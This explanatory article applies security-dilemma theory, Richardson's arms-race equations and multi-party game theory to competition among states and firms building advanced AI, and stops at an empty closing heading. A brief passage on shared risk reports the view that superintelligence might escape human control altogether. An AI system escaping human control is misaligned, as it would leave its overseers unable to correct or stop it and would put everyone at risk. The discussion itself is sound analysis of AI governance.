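# Security dilemmas among three or more competitors in an AI arms race

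## The security dilemma between two rivals

A security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes for its own security make others less secure, so that they respond in kind. The idea comes from international relations, where it helps explain how states that only want to keep what they have can end up in an arms race or a war. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now apply it to the competition to build advanced AI. That competition has more than two parties, some of them firms, but much of the theory developed around pairs of rivals, such as the United States and the Soviet Union, and the two-party version is the easiest place to start.

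People use the phrase "AI arms race" for two overlapping competitions. In one, states build AI into their armed forces for weapons, surveillance, cyber operations and attack planning. In the other, states and firms compete to build the most capable general systems first. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) define in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some people believe that whoever builds AGI first could dominate everyone else, and Rendall et al. argue that this possibility alone could set off an intense security dilemma.

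The theory fits firms less closely than states. A firm that loses may go bankrupt, but nobody invades it, and its government could make every firm in the country follow the same safety rules. Firms in different countries have no such common authority over them, and neither do governments.

### Fear without an authority above

Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, which starts from groups that live side by side "without being organized into a higher unity". Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the lack of a government rather than chaos. Any such group has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so it gathers power. This makes its neighbours less secure, so they prepare for the worst and gather power too. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, the process continues even if none of them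 is greedy.

Wars are far rarer than they would be if the security dilemma were always severe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) examined what makes it milder or more severe. He notes that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, but a state rarely has such a harmless way to protect itself. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever British ministers intended.

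Uncertainty about intentions makes this worse. A government that trusts its rival's current leaders can't be sure of the next ones, because no leader can bind a successor. Governments also misjudge how their rivals see them. In 1949 the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. On that reasoning, a rival that objects must be planning aggression, and its arming calls for more arming in reply. The result is a spiral in which parties that only want security keep arming in response to each other.

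The opposite mistake is also possible, because diagnosing a security dilemma requires a judgment about what the rival wants, and that judgment can be wrong. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Jervis thinks their policy would have suited a Germany that was content with its position, but that it helped to destroy Europe.

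### Offence, defence, and telling them apart

Jervis identifies two variables that decide how severe the dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. He assesses the balance partly by asking whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack.

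Suppose that fifty cents is enough to offset each dollar a rival spends. If the rival spends an extra $100 million, the other side responds with $50 million, the rival answers with $25 million, and the total added spending levels off at about $200 million. If it takes $1.50 to offset each dollar, the responses grow to $150 million, then $225 million, with no natural stopping point. The balance also matters in a crisis, because each side has a reason to strike first if a given force does better by attacking than by waiting.

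The other variable is whether observers can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Forts can protect a border but can't be used to invade, so a state that buys only forts gives its neighbours some evidence that its plans are peaceful. If it starts buying tanks, they have warning that it may attack. Governments that can identify offensive arms can also agree to ban them.

Whether a weapon is offensive or defensive can determine whether a rival has to match it, as nuclear missiles show. Submarine-launched missiles are of little use for attacking the other side's submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without the other having to match them. Land-based missiles can hit other land-based missiles, so each side has to monitor how many the other has. Jervis admits that many weapons are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel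 in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, which look purely defensive.

The two variables together give four cases:

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones | The worst case: peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors, and everyone has a reason to strike first | A security dilemma, but a milder one; peaceful states can often find policies that suit them all |
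| Observers can tell them apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get some warning | The safest case |

Experts disagree about whether AI favours offence or defence, partly because the answer varies by field. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI often favours the attacker. They reason that a cure for an engineered pathogen takes longer to develop than the pathogen takes to spread, and that someone attacking critical infrastructure needs to find only one flaw, while the defender has to patch them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more guarded. It cites one study that suggests offence is ahead in biosecurity, but holds that in general the balance can move either way, sometimes unpredictably.

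Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI would affect each. Some of the opposing arguments nearly mirror each other. For example, attackers need only one success, but they also have to get through every layer of defence. He concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer and called his own assessments preliminary. That seems a better guide than concluding from two unusually bad cases that offence generally has the advantage.

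The highest stakes are in nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues describe a worry that AI could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and the political scientist James Fearon's reply that countermeasures could defeat even a very advanced AI. They add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were unjustified. Jervis recounts a precedent from before 1914, when European governments believed that the attacker had a large advantage and planned accordingly. They learned in the trenches that the defender had the advantage.

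Offensive uses of AI can be hard to tell from defensive ones. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, uses the example of automated penetration testing, in which an AI system probes a network for weak points. A defender runs the software to find and fix them, but an attacker can use the same software to break in.

Chips have the same problem. The same chips can train a model for drug discovery or one for choosing military targets, and a photograph of the data centre won't show which. Uranium at least differs physically, because civilian power stations use a low-enriched form and weapons need a highly enriched one.

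*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) draws this comparison with nuclear programmes, and rates AI's civilian and military uses "inseparable" and its software "unobservable". These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they fit software better than hardware, because a large data centre is hard to hide even if outsiders cannot see what runs in it. A government also cannot count its rival's AI as it would count planes or missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often measure the wrong thing, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead.

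AI therefore belongs mostly in the top row of the table. Its column is still an open question, and the answer probably differs between uses such as biological weapons and the defence of computer networks.

### Two ways to fail

Game theory explains more exactly why two parties might race when both would gain from restraint. Each party can either restrain, by holding back from arming or risky development, or race, by going ahead. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher numbers are better.

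Prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. Racing is one point better either way. B faces the same choice, so both race and each gets 2, when each could have had 3 if both had restrained. Trust would not change this, because A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain.

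Assurance game:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the 3 and the 4 are swapped, so each party prefers joint restraint to racing alone. The game is also known as the stag hunt, after Rousseau's story, in which hunters can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. Each party now does best by matching the other, so neither has a reason to change if both restrain or if both race.

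Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain. On average A gets 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* by restraining and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* by racing. Restraint is better only if *p* is above 1/2. B makes the same calculation about A, and each may worry about what the other expects. Both can end up racing and getting 2, even though both want the 4 from mutual restraint, because neither is confident enough that the other will restrain.

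How much confidence they need depends on what happens to a party that restrains alone. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited this way drives the dilemma more than anything else. If the payoff for restraining alone falls from 1 to −3, A needs *p* to be above 5/6 to restrain. A state is in roughly this position if it expects that a rival with better AI could disarm it.

Cooperation fails in the prisoner's dilemma because each party has an incentive to race, and in the assurance game because the parties mistrust each other, so the remedies differ. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance by penalising the party that races. Jervis notes that if the parties expect to meet again indefinitely, the game comes to resemble the stag hunt. In the assurance game, inspection may be enough, because it can give each party confidence that the other is holding back.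 Which game describes AI depends on what the parties believe. A government that expects lasting dominance from coming first has something like the payoffs in the first table. A government that thinks a race would probably end in disaster for the winner too has payoffs closer to those in the second.

### Safety as something others can enjoy

Parties also decide how much safety work to do, which includes testing systems, protecting them from theft and misuse, and studying how to keep them under control. This decision raises separate problems, some of which would exist even if no party feared attack.

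A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they have paid for it, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A sea wall, for example, protects every house behind it, including those whose owners didn't help pay for it. Published research on how to control AI systems is similar. Other safety work mainly protects the developer's own customers, so not all safety work is a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether and how the idea is useful for advanced AI, drawing on climate change, nuclear safety and global health.

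Free riding means benefiting from others' safety work while contributing less to it oneself. The man behind the sea wall is a free rider because he would rather his neighbours paid for it, though he doesn't object to the wall and isn't competing with them. Free riding also occurs in military alliances, and Jervis partly blames it for the collapse of three coalitions against Napoleon.

Skimping means cutting one's own safety work to gain speed. A courier paid per delivery may skip the brake check to fit in one more trip. He does this to get ahead of the other couriers, whereas a free rider relies on others' safety work for protection. From outside, both may look like too little safety work, but sharing the burden of safety more fairly won't stop a party that skimps in order to win.

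Shared risk is the chance of a disaster that harms every party, whoever causes it. Rendall and colleagues think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, poses this kind of risk because it might escape human control altogether. They regard this as the new element in an AI race, since earlier arms races already carried the dangers of falling behind and of war.

### Questions that need a third party

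When there are only two rivals, each one's weapons can threaten only the other. With three, the same weapons may frighten one neighbour and reassure another. Jervis observes that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other armed. A state also has to decide how many enemies it should be ready to fight at once. Jervis thought it next to impossible for every state in a system to be able to hold off several neighbours alone.

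In a two-party model, each side has only one other party to rely on for safety work, and knows whom to blame if the work doesn't get done. With five parties, each can hope that some of the other four will do it, and the five may disagree about what share of the cost is fair for a small firm or a poor state.

An agreement between two rivals needs both of them to sign. Among five, three or four might gain by restraining themselves together even if the rest keep racing. Or a single refusal might ruin the agreement, as in a stag hunt, where everyone loses the stag if one hunter leaves to chase a rabbit.

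## Theory: how arming spreads among three or more rivals

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race, which Lewis Fry Richardson began during the First World War, is for two countries. Its equations describe the kind of spiral that a security dilemma can set off. They extend easily to three or more parties, with each new rival pushing all the others to arm more, but this result depends on an assumption about fear that may not hold.

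### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be the amount of arms that A has and *y* the amount that B has. In the notation of Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, the equations are:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The left side of the first equation is how fast A's arms are growing. The term *ky* is A's reaction to its rival, so A arms faster the more B has. The term *ax*, which Richardson called fatigue, slows A's arming because the arms it already has take money and effort to maintain. The last term, *g*, is a grievance that A holds against B however many arms either of them has, and it is negative if A feels goodwill instead. B's equation has the same three terms with its own numbers.

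Suppose that the two are identical, with *a* = 1, *k* = 0.4 and *g* = 1. If each has 1 unit of arms, each adds arms at a rate of 0.4 − 1 + 1 = 0.4 units a year. If each has 2 units, each cuts them at a rate of 0.2 units a year. Arms neither grow nor shrink at the resting level, which is *g*/(*a* − *k*) = 1/0.6, or about 1.67 units.

They settle there only because *k* is smaller than *a*. If *k* were larger, each increase would provoke a reaction stronger than the drag, and two countries with a grievance would keep arming until something outside the equations stopped them. If the countries are not identical, the condition for settling is that *kl* is smaller than *ab*.

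### Adding rivals

Now let there be *n* equal parties, each reacting to all the others. For any party *i*:

d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *k* × (the sum of the others' arms) − *axᵢ* + *g*

Subtracting one party's equation from another's shows that the gap between them shrinks at the rate *a* + *k*. Parties that start with different amounts therefore end up with the same amount, and it is enough to follow the common level, *x*. Each party faces *n* − 1 others, so the sum of their arms is (*n* − 1)*x*, and the equation becomes:

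d*x*/d*t* = (*n* − 1)*kx* − *ax* + *g*

Arms levels settle if (*n* − 1)*k* < *a*, and they settle at *g*/(*a* − (*n* − 1)*k*). With the same numbers as before (*g* = 1, *k* = 0.4, *a* = 1), two parties settle at 1.67 and three settle at 5. Four never settle, because (*n* − 1)*k* is 1.2, which is greater than the drag, *a*.

Adding a third party raises total arms from 3.3 to 15, partly because the first two each triple their own. Four parties do not settle at a stable level, although any two or three of them would have done so without the others. Smith notes that three countries can likewise be unstable together even when every pair is stable.

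The number of parties needed to start a runaway arms race depends on *k*. If *k* were 0.3, four parties would settle at 10, and adding a fifth would make their arming grow without limit. The parties in this example are also equal. A small newcomer that hardly worried the others would have a much smaller effect.

Hunter (1980), in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race*, got an even worse result for three countries that are all hostile to one another. Each fears an alliance of the other two, and the race grows without limit. For example, if each wants to match the other two combined, three countries with 10 ships apiece all want 20, and once they have 20 they all want 40.

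### Whether fears add up

All of this assumes that a party reacts to each rival as strongly as it would if that rival were the only one, so a party with three rivals is three times as alarmed as a party with one. But governments and firms have limited attention. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that as the number of powers grows, each can give less attention to any one of the others, which makes a runaway race less likely.

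Their argument can be put into the equations by assuming that each party divides a fixed amount of attention equally among its *n* − 1 rivals, so that its reaction to each is *k*/(*n* − 1). The *n* − 1 cancels when the reactions are added up, so the resting level is *g*/(*a* − *k*) for any number of parties.

| Number of parties | Resting level if each rival adds fear | Resting level if attention is divided |
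|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 4 | None: arms keep growing | 1.67 |

The effect of the number of rivals therefore comes entirely from an assumption about how parties respond to several threats at once. Real parties probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Before the First World War, for instance, Britain aimed for a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which meant adding up two rivals and leaving out the rest.

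The effect of adding a rival probably also depends on what the parties fear. A firm that wants the best AI model only has to beat whoever is ahead, so a fifth competitor changes little unless it might take the lead. A government that fears AI-assisted attacks on its power grid has more to worry about with each new rival capable of launching them.

### Friends and alarmed bystanders

Parties don't have to be hostile to everyone. The *k* for a friend's arms can be zero if they cause no alarm, or negative if they let a party manage with fewer of its own.

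If the four parties that never settled form two alliances of two, and each ignores its ally's arms and reacts only to its two opponents, all four settle at 5. If each instead treats its ally's arms as a substitute for its own, with a *k* of −0.4, they settle at 1.67, the same level as two parties alone. Alliances don't always stop the race, though. Six parties in two alliances of three face three opponents each, so if they merely ignore their allies' arms, their total reaction is again 1.2 and the race never ends.

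Hunter also found that alliances eventually lead countries to cut their arms. When two countries ally against the third, arms rise until the weaker side approaches parity, and then both sides cut back. If one country signs secret treaties with each of the other two, it can start disarming immediately, while the other two build up until they reach parity and then cut back too.

With three parties, arms that A builds because of B can also alarm C. Suppose A and B each have a grievance of 1 as before, while C has no grievance and arms only in response to the other two. Solving the three equations with *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.4 gives A and B about 3.6 each and C about 2.9. C arms heavily despite having no grievance, and A and B each end up with more than twice the arms they would have had without C.

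A could arm against B without threatening C if its weapons worked only against B. A fort on the border with B, for example, does no harm to C. AI is harder to aim at one rival, because a more capable general system is more capable against everyone. A third party can also undo restraint between the other two. When the United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, officials blamed Russian violations. But Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, thinks the main target was China, whose missiles the treaty did not limit.

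### Passing the buck and joining the chain gang

Alliances can also drag states into their allies' wars, or lead them to rely on others to confront a shared threat. Kenneth Waltz described both problems in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which compared a world of two great powers with a world of several. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Christensen and Snyder tried to work out when each would occur.

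Buck-passing means leaving others to stop a rising threat. A state may want to avoid the expense, or it may hope to come out stronger while the others wear each other down. When Hitler's troops occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's opportunity to take the lead. Buck-passing resembles free riding on safety work, except that the benefit others provide is deterrence. If enough states pass the buck, an aggressor can defeat them one at a time.

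Chain-ganging is the opposite mistake. Allies of roughly equal strength need each other to survive, so they can't restrain a reckless partner by threatening to stay out of its war. Waltz's example was 1914, when Germany felt it had to follow Austria-Hungary because its ally's collapse would have left it alone in the middle of Europe.

Waltz's theory doesn't predict which mistake will occur. Christensen and Snyder thought this depended on what leaders believed about Jervis's offence-defence balance. Leaders who think attack is easy expect an ally to fall before help can arrive, so they commit themselves in advance and fight from the first day. Leaders who think defence is strong expect the ally to hold out for a while and the attacker to be exhausted even if it wins, so they think it is safe to wait.

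European leaders believed before 1914 that attackers had the advantage, and in the 1930s, remembering the trenches, that defenders did. According to Christensen and Snyder, they were almost exactly wrong both times. If the same reasoning applies to AI, governments that think it favours attackers will tie themselves closely to their allies, while those that think it favours defenders will leave other states to confront a rival. They may act on these beliefs even if they are wrong.

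Christensen and Snyder built their explanation to fit two cases, so its fit with those cases is weak evidence for it. They considered and rejected several rival explanations, but admit that they did not look hard for evidence on one of them. According to that explanation, governments in the 1930s avoided tight alliances because they blamed such alliances for the First World War. *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) argues that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War was not an example of it.

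In the example with two alliances, arms were lowest when each party let its ally's arms replace its own. This is a good outcome if all four parties only want to be safe. But if one alliance is planning an attack, it may mean that each member of the other alliance is buck-passing, leaving its defence to its partner. The equations give the amount of arms but not what the parties intend to do with them.

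### Are two powers steadier than many?

Waltz thought that two great powers were safer than several, partly because they avoid both of these problems. Neither needs its allies to survive, so a small ally can't drag it into a war. Neither can pass the buck, because no other state is strong enough to stop its rival. Each also has only one main rival to watch, so it is less likely to misjudge that rival. Waltz had the Cold War in mind, and he attributed some of the safety to nuclear forces that could survive a first strike and hit back.

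Deutsch and Singer disagreed. Besides their point about attention, they argued that when there are several powers, an opponent on one issue is often a partner on another, so hostility is less likely to build up along a single divide. With two blocs, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other. They thought a tight two-bloc system was considerably less stable than a system of several powers, though they did not expect the latter to last forever.

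Both sides accepted that a government with many rivals would have to divide its attention among them. One side concluded that it would arm less against each rival, and Waltz replied that it would misread them more often. They could both be right, because a government that gives each rival a quarter of its attention may well arm less against each of them and also be worse at telling which one is about to attack.

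In *Bipolarity and War*, Wayman (1984) tested the two views on data about the major powers from 1816 to 1965. He separated two questions that the debate had treated as one: whether two states hold most of the power, and whether states cluster into two hostile blocs. Wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, as Waltz would expect. In the twentieth century, war was more likely when states had clustered into two blocs, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, but the nineteenth-century data did not support this. These are correlations among a handful of great powers, and Wayman calls the results ambiguous at points. They do suggest that alignment matters as well as the number of parties, because five parties in two blocs may behave differently from five unaligned ones.

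Wagner used game theory in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* and found that systems of two, three, four or five states could all be stable when one state's gain was another's loss, and that three was, in one well-defined sense, the most stable number. This would be hard to check against history. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* points out that systems with exactly three great powers have received little scholarly attention, even though many people now count China, Russia and the United States as three.

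Some of the disagreement is about what "stable" means. Deutsch and Singer call a system stable if most states survive, none comes to dominate and no large war breaks out. Richardson calls it stable if arms return to a resting level. A system could easily meet one definition but not the other. Smith points out that runaway arming may end in bankruptcy instead of war, and that a war can start without an arms race.

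### Huntington's objection

In *Arms Races*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) defined an arms race as a competition between two states or two coalitions, and called the idea of a "general" arms race among many states fallacious. When many states arm at once, he argued, either they are not responding to each other or they are engaged in several separate two-state rivalries. All thirteen races on his list, which runs from 1840 to the nuclear competition of his own day, have two sides.

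He also gave a reason to expect less arming among many powers. A state can balance a threat by building weapons or by finding allies. When there are many states of similar strength, allies are easy to find and quarrels don't last long enough for a sustained race. He thought the Italian city-states of the Renaissance came closest to this pattern, relying on diplomacy, treachery and surprise attack. The pressure to build arms is greatest when the major powers have already paired off and nobody is left to change sides.

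In 1971 Colin Gray, a scholar of strategy, replied that the naval building of the early 1890s was too complicated to explain as rivalries between pairs of countries. Zagare quotes Gray's example, in which Britain was watching France and Russia while France was watching Italy and Germany, and adds the naval competition between Britain, the United States and Japan that ended with a treaty in 1922. Zagare finds Huntington's claim dubious.

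Huntington's own list helps to show why. It includes one race between Britain and the United States and another between Japan and the United States, both starting in 1916, so some of the same American ships presumably count in each. The list is accurate, but it leaves out that a ship built with one rival in mind could worry the other.

More importantly, even if every larger race is a sum of two-party races, each pair can't necessarily be studied alone. Richardson's equation for *n* parties is such a sum, because every reaction in it is one party responding to one other. Yet the four parties in the example keep arming forever, when any two of them alone would have stopped. Huntington's approach works if arms meant for one rival go unnoticed by the rest. His point about alliances is harder to answer, because the equations treat friendships and hostilities as fixed, whereas real states can change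 them.

### How well the equations fit

Richardson tested his model on military spending in the years before the First World War. He treated the opposing alliances as two parties, so this did not test the version for many parties. In his account, each side's reaction to the other was stronger than the drag on its own spending, but some goodwill held arming back. As a result, spending shrinks if the total is below a certain level and grows faster and faster if the total is above it.

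Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reprints Lewis Fry Richardson's conclusion that goodwill would just have covered £194 million of defence spending by the four nations concerned. They spent £199 million in 1909, less than 3 per cent more. That is a small difference on which to base an explanation of a world war, especially since such estimates can change with the exchange rates used to compare countries.

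Spending did grow at an accelerating rate, and Richardson took this as support. But Smith explains that pressures within each country, such as a politically influential arms industry, could produce the same curve without either side reacting to the other. It could also arise if both countries were responding to a third. So two AI developers whose spending rises together aren't necessarily racing each other. Both may be chasing a third firm, or all of them may be buying more chips because customers want more AI.

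Smith reports that surveys of later attempts to fit Richardson's equations find only limited evidence of stable equations of this type. India and Pakistan were one of the better cases, with a fairly steady pattern of action and reaction in their military spending from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down after that, at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

Part of the trouble is that Richardson never defined the arms or the parties. Arms could be spending, warships, warheads or even feelings of hostility, and parties could be countries, alliances or terrorist groups. A researcher can keep changing the measure, the period and the form of the equation until the result looks right.

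The equations become harder to estimate as the number of parties grows. Two parties have two reactions to estimate, A's to B and B's to A. Five parties have twenty, plus a drag and a grievance for each party. Competition between today's leading AI developers has produced only a few years of data. For now, the equations are more useful for checking an argument than for forecasting. They can show that the number of rivals matters if fears add up, but not how far fears add up in any real case.

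The parties in the equations also never choose anything. Richardson described the equations as "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They cannot show what would happen if a government considered its rivals' likely responses before arming, or if several governments agreed to stop arming.

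## Theory: the choice to arm as a game of three or more

Game theory models the decision to arm, which Richardson's equations leave out. The prisoner's dilemma often becomes harder to escape when it is extended from two parties to three or more, because pairs of parties face the same temptation to arm as single ones. But some of the parties may also gain by restraining themselves together even if the others won't join, a way out that two rivals don't have.

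### Three states that all prefer to race

Each of the three states in Zagare's game regards both of the others as potential adversaries, and either restrains or races. Their payoffs depend on how many of them restrain:

| | Each restrainer gets | Each racer gets |
|---|---|---|
| All three restrain | 1 | – |
| Two restrain, one races | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| One restrains, two race | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| All three race | – | 0 |

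If B and C both restrain, A gets 4/3 by racing and 1 by restraining. If only one of them restrains, A gets 2/3 by racing and 1/3 by restraining. If neither does, A gets 0 by racing and −1/3 by restraining. A therefore gets 1/3 more by racing, whatever B and C do. B and C face the same choice, so all three race and get 0, although each would get 1 if all three restrained.

So far this is the two-party trap with an extra state in it. Zagare thinks it is worse because pairs fall into it too. Suppose A announces that it will race whatever happens, and B and C meet to decide what to do. Their combined payoff is 2/3 if both restrain, 1/3 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. As a pair they should restrain, even with A racing. But either of them can raise its own payoff from 1/3 to 2/3 by breaking the deal, and if both break it, their combined payoff falls to 0. The same is true of the other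 two pairs and of all three states together.

Zagare admits that these payoffs show the problem in its most extreme form. Any gain by one state threatens both of the others, so no state has an ally whose arms reassure it.

### Where the payoffs come from

The fractions follow from two numbers. Each state that restrains itself produces a benefit of 2, such as a lower chance of war, which all three states share equally whether or not they restrain themselves. That state alone also loses 1, perhaps through trouble at home or feeling less secure. If two states restrain themselves, the total benefit is 4, or 4/3 each. The racer keeps its full 4/3, and each of the other two has 1/3 left after subtracting its loss.

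With *n* parties, a party that restrains gives up 1 and gets back 2/*n* as its share of the benefit it produces. If there are only two parties, it gets back exactly what it gave up, so it is indifferent between restraining and racing. By restraining, it loses 1/3 with three parties, 0.6 with five and 0.8 with ten. Yet if everyone restrains, each party still gains 1, however many there are. On these numbers, adding a third party turns indifference into a strict dilemma, and each further party strengthens the temptation to race.

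The change comes at three parties only because the benefit is 2. Let *r* be the total benefit that each restrainer produces per unit it gives up. *The Possibility of Cooperation* (Taylor 1987) shows that the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever *r* is between 1 and *n*, the number of parties. If *r* is 2.5, two parties will both restrain without any agreement, because each gets back 1.25 for every 1 it gives up. With a third party, each gets back only 0.83, so all three race. If *r* is 1.5, two parties are already in a prisoner's dilemma.

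A bigger assumption in the word "share" is that each party's benefit shrinks as more parties join, as if they were dividing a fixed sum of money. Peace may not work this way, since a lower chance of war between A and B may be worth just as much to B after C arrives. The economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups tend to fail at joint projects where small ones may succeed. *Paradox of group size*, a sociological paper on his argument, holds that close analysis does not support this claim, partly because it matters whether one person's enjoyment of a benefit reduces another's.

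Suppose instead that each restrainer gives every party 2/3, however many parties there are. A party that restrains itself then loses 1/3 on balance, whether the group has three members or fifty. Racing is still the better choice for each party, but the temptation to race no longer grows with the number of parties, and the reward for universal restraint grows a great deal.

Some benefits of restraint in AI probably don't shrink as more parties share them. A lower chance of a disaster that would harm everyone is worth as much to the fifth party as to the second. But one party's restraint may remove less of the danger when four others could cause the same disaster. The effect of the number of parties depends on an assumption that nobody has measured, as it does in Richardson's equations, which add up each party's fears of the others.

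### Coalitions smaller than the whole

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that if two people can coordinate on whether they act together, neither can free ride on the other unless one is in effect an altruist. With three or more, some may have reason to act without the rest.

If *m* of the *n* parties restrain and the rest race, each restrainer gets *rm*/*n* − 1. This is better than the 0 they would get in an all-out race if

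*m* > *n*/*r*

A group that meets this condition without including everyone is a cooperating coalition. When *r* is 2, the coalition needs more than half of the parties, which means two of three, three of five, or six of ten. With five parties, the three restrainers get 0.2 each, while the two racers get 1.2 each without contributing any restraint.

In a three-party game, no such coalition exists if *r* is below 1.5. At 1.4, two restrainers would each end up slightly worse off than if everyone had raced, so none has reason to restrain unless all three do. Zagare concludes that agreements are most likely when the parties have a large common interest in them or when they give up little by restraining themselves, as in Antarctica.

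Adding parties raises the number of members that a coalition needs, but it also makes it easier for an agreement to hold without one party, since one racer among ten parties does less damage than one among three. A coalition of all the parties but one is worthwhile for its members if *r* is above *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 1.5 for three parties, 1.25 for five and about 1.11 for ten.

None of this explains how the coalition would form, because each member would still do better by leaving it. In the case of five, a member that leaves raises its payoff from 0.2 to 0.8, as long as the other two stay. Zagare suggests that an outside shock might lead parties to cooperate, at least for a while. His examples include Angola in 1975, where factions backed by the United States and by China suddenly cooperated because a faction backed by the Soviet Union was about to win.

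A very large state might also act as a coalition by itself. If one state receives 60 per cent of the total benefit, it gains 1.2 from its own restraint and gives up 1, so it will hold back even if no other state does. The smaller states can then keep racing while benefiting from its restraint.

### Buying in the last racer

Once a cooperating coalition exists, it may be able to pay the others to join. Schofield (1975) argued in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Olson's Game of Collective Action* that any coalition above a certain size must keep growing until it includes everyone, if its members are rational.

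Zagare's game shows how side payments can make restraint better for all three players. Suppose that A and B restrain and get 1/3 each, while C races and gets 4/3, for a total of 2. If C also restrained, each would get 1, for a total of 3. A and B could then give C 1/3 each, leaving C with 5/3 and each of them with 2/3. All three would get 1/3 more than if C raced. If A and B contribute equally, any total for C between 4/3 and 7/3 would leave all three better off.

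The method works for larger groups because the coalition gains more from a new member than the new member loses. If three of five parties already restrain, a fourth that joins them loses 0.6. The original three gain 0.4 each, or 1.2 in total, so they can cover its loss and still gain. Zagare sees similar bargaining in the naval talks of 1921, where Britain and the United States made concessions to bring in Japan.

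Several things could stop this. The parties must be able to pay each other in something that works like money, and a government may not accept money, or even technology, in exchange for what it regards as its survival. Schofield's method also assumes that members keep their bargains. If A and B paid C in advance, C could take the 2/3, race anyway and end up with 2, more than the 5/3 it would get by keeping the bargain. A and B would have to pay in instalments that stop if C races.

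The incentives are even worse before the bargaining starts, because every party would rather hold out than restrain first. A and B, who restrained first, finish with 2/3 each, while C, who held out, finishes with 5/3. With five parties, a party also benefits from being the last to join, since the fifth gains 0.4 when the fourth joins and gives nothing in return.

Taylor describes the result as a game of chicken, in which each party tries to be the first to commit to racing, so that the others have to form the coalition without it. If any three of five parties are enough, there are ten possible coalitions, and each party prefers one of the four that leave it out. Some writers expected a scramble in which no coalition would form. Taylor thinks this conclusion goes beyond what the theory supports, and that cautious parties might form a coalition rather than risk having none.

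Schofield's result is therefore weaker than it first appears, though still useful. It shows that the gains are large enough for every party to benefit by joining a coalition, but not who will show restraint first, and no coalition can grow until someone does. Zagare himself calls the conditions for ending a race among several states "quite restrictive".

### Putting restraint to a vote

Hardin (1971), in *Collective action as an agreeable n‐prisoners' dilemma*, found that if the members of a group could vote on outcomes instead of each choosing what to do, the outcome in which everyone contributes and everyone benefits would beat any other in a head-to-head vote. This is another result that does not hold with only two parties.

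If the three states in Zagare's game voted between outcomes, universal restraint would beat a world where only C races by two votes to one. All three would vote for restraint over an all-out race, and also over a world where two states race, because even the racers get only 2/3 there. In a two-party prisoner's dilemma, a vote between joint restraint and a world where only one party races would be a tie.

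Hardin's theorem covers only outcomes that he counts as realizable, and this restriction matters if the benefit is small. When *r* is 1.2, universal restraint is worth 0.2 to each of three states, but two of them would vote for the third to restrain alone, because they would then get 0.4 each. The third state would get −0.6, which it could avoid by racing, so the theorem presumably excludes this kind of outcome.

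A vote on mutual restraint removes the danger of being the only party to hold back, because the motion binds everyone if it passes and nobody if it fails. *How Democracy Resolves Conflict in Difficult Games*, by Brams and Kilgour, turns the prisoner's dilemma into such a vote, between the cooperative outcome and the worse one that the players would otherwise reach. Voting for cooperation is then always rational.

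But somebody has to enforce the result. Five firms in one country could sensibly support a law even if each would break a voluntary agreement with the same terms. Zagare notes, however, that international bodies without enforcement powers may never reach the outcome that most of their members want.

### When the parties meet again

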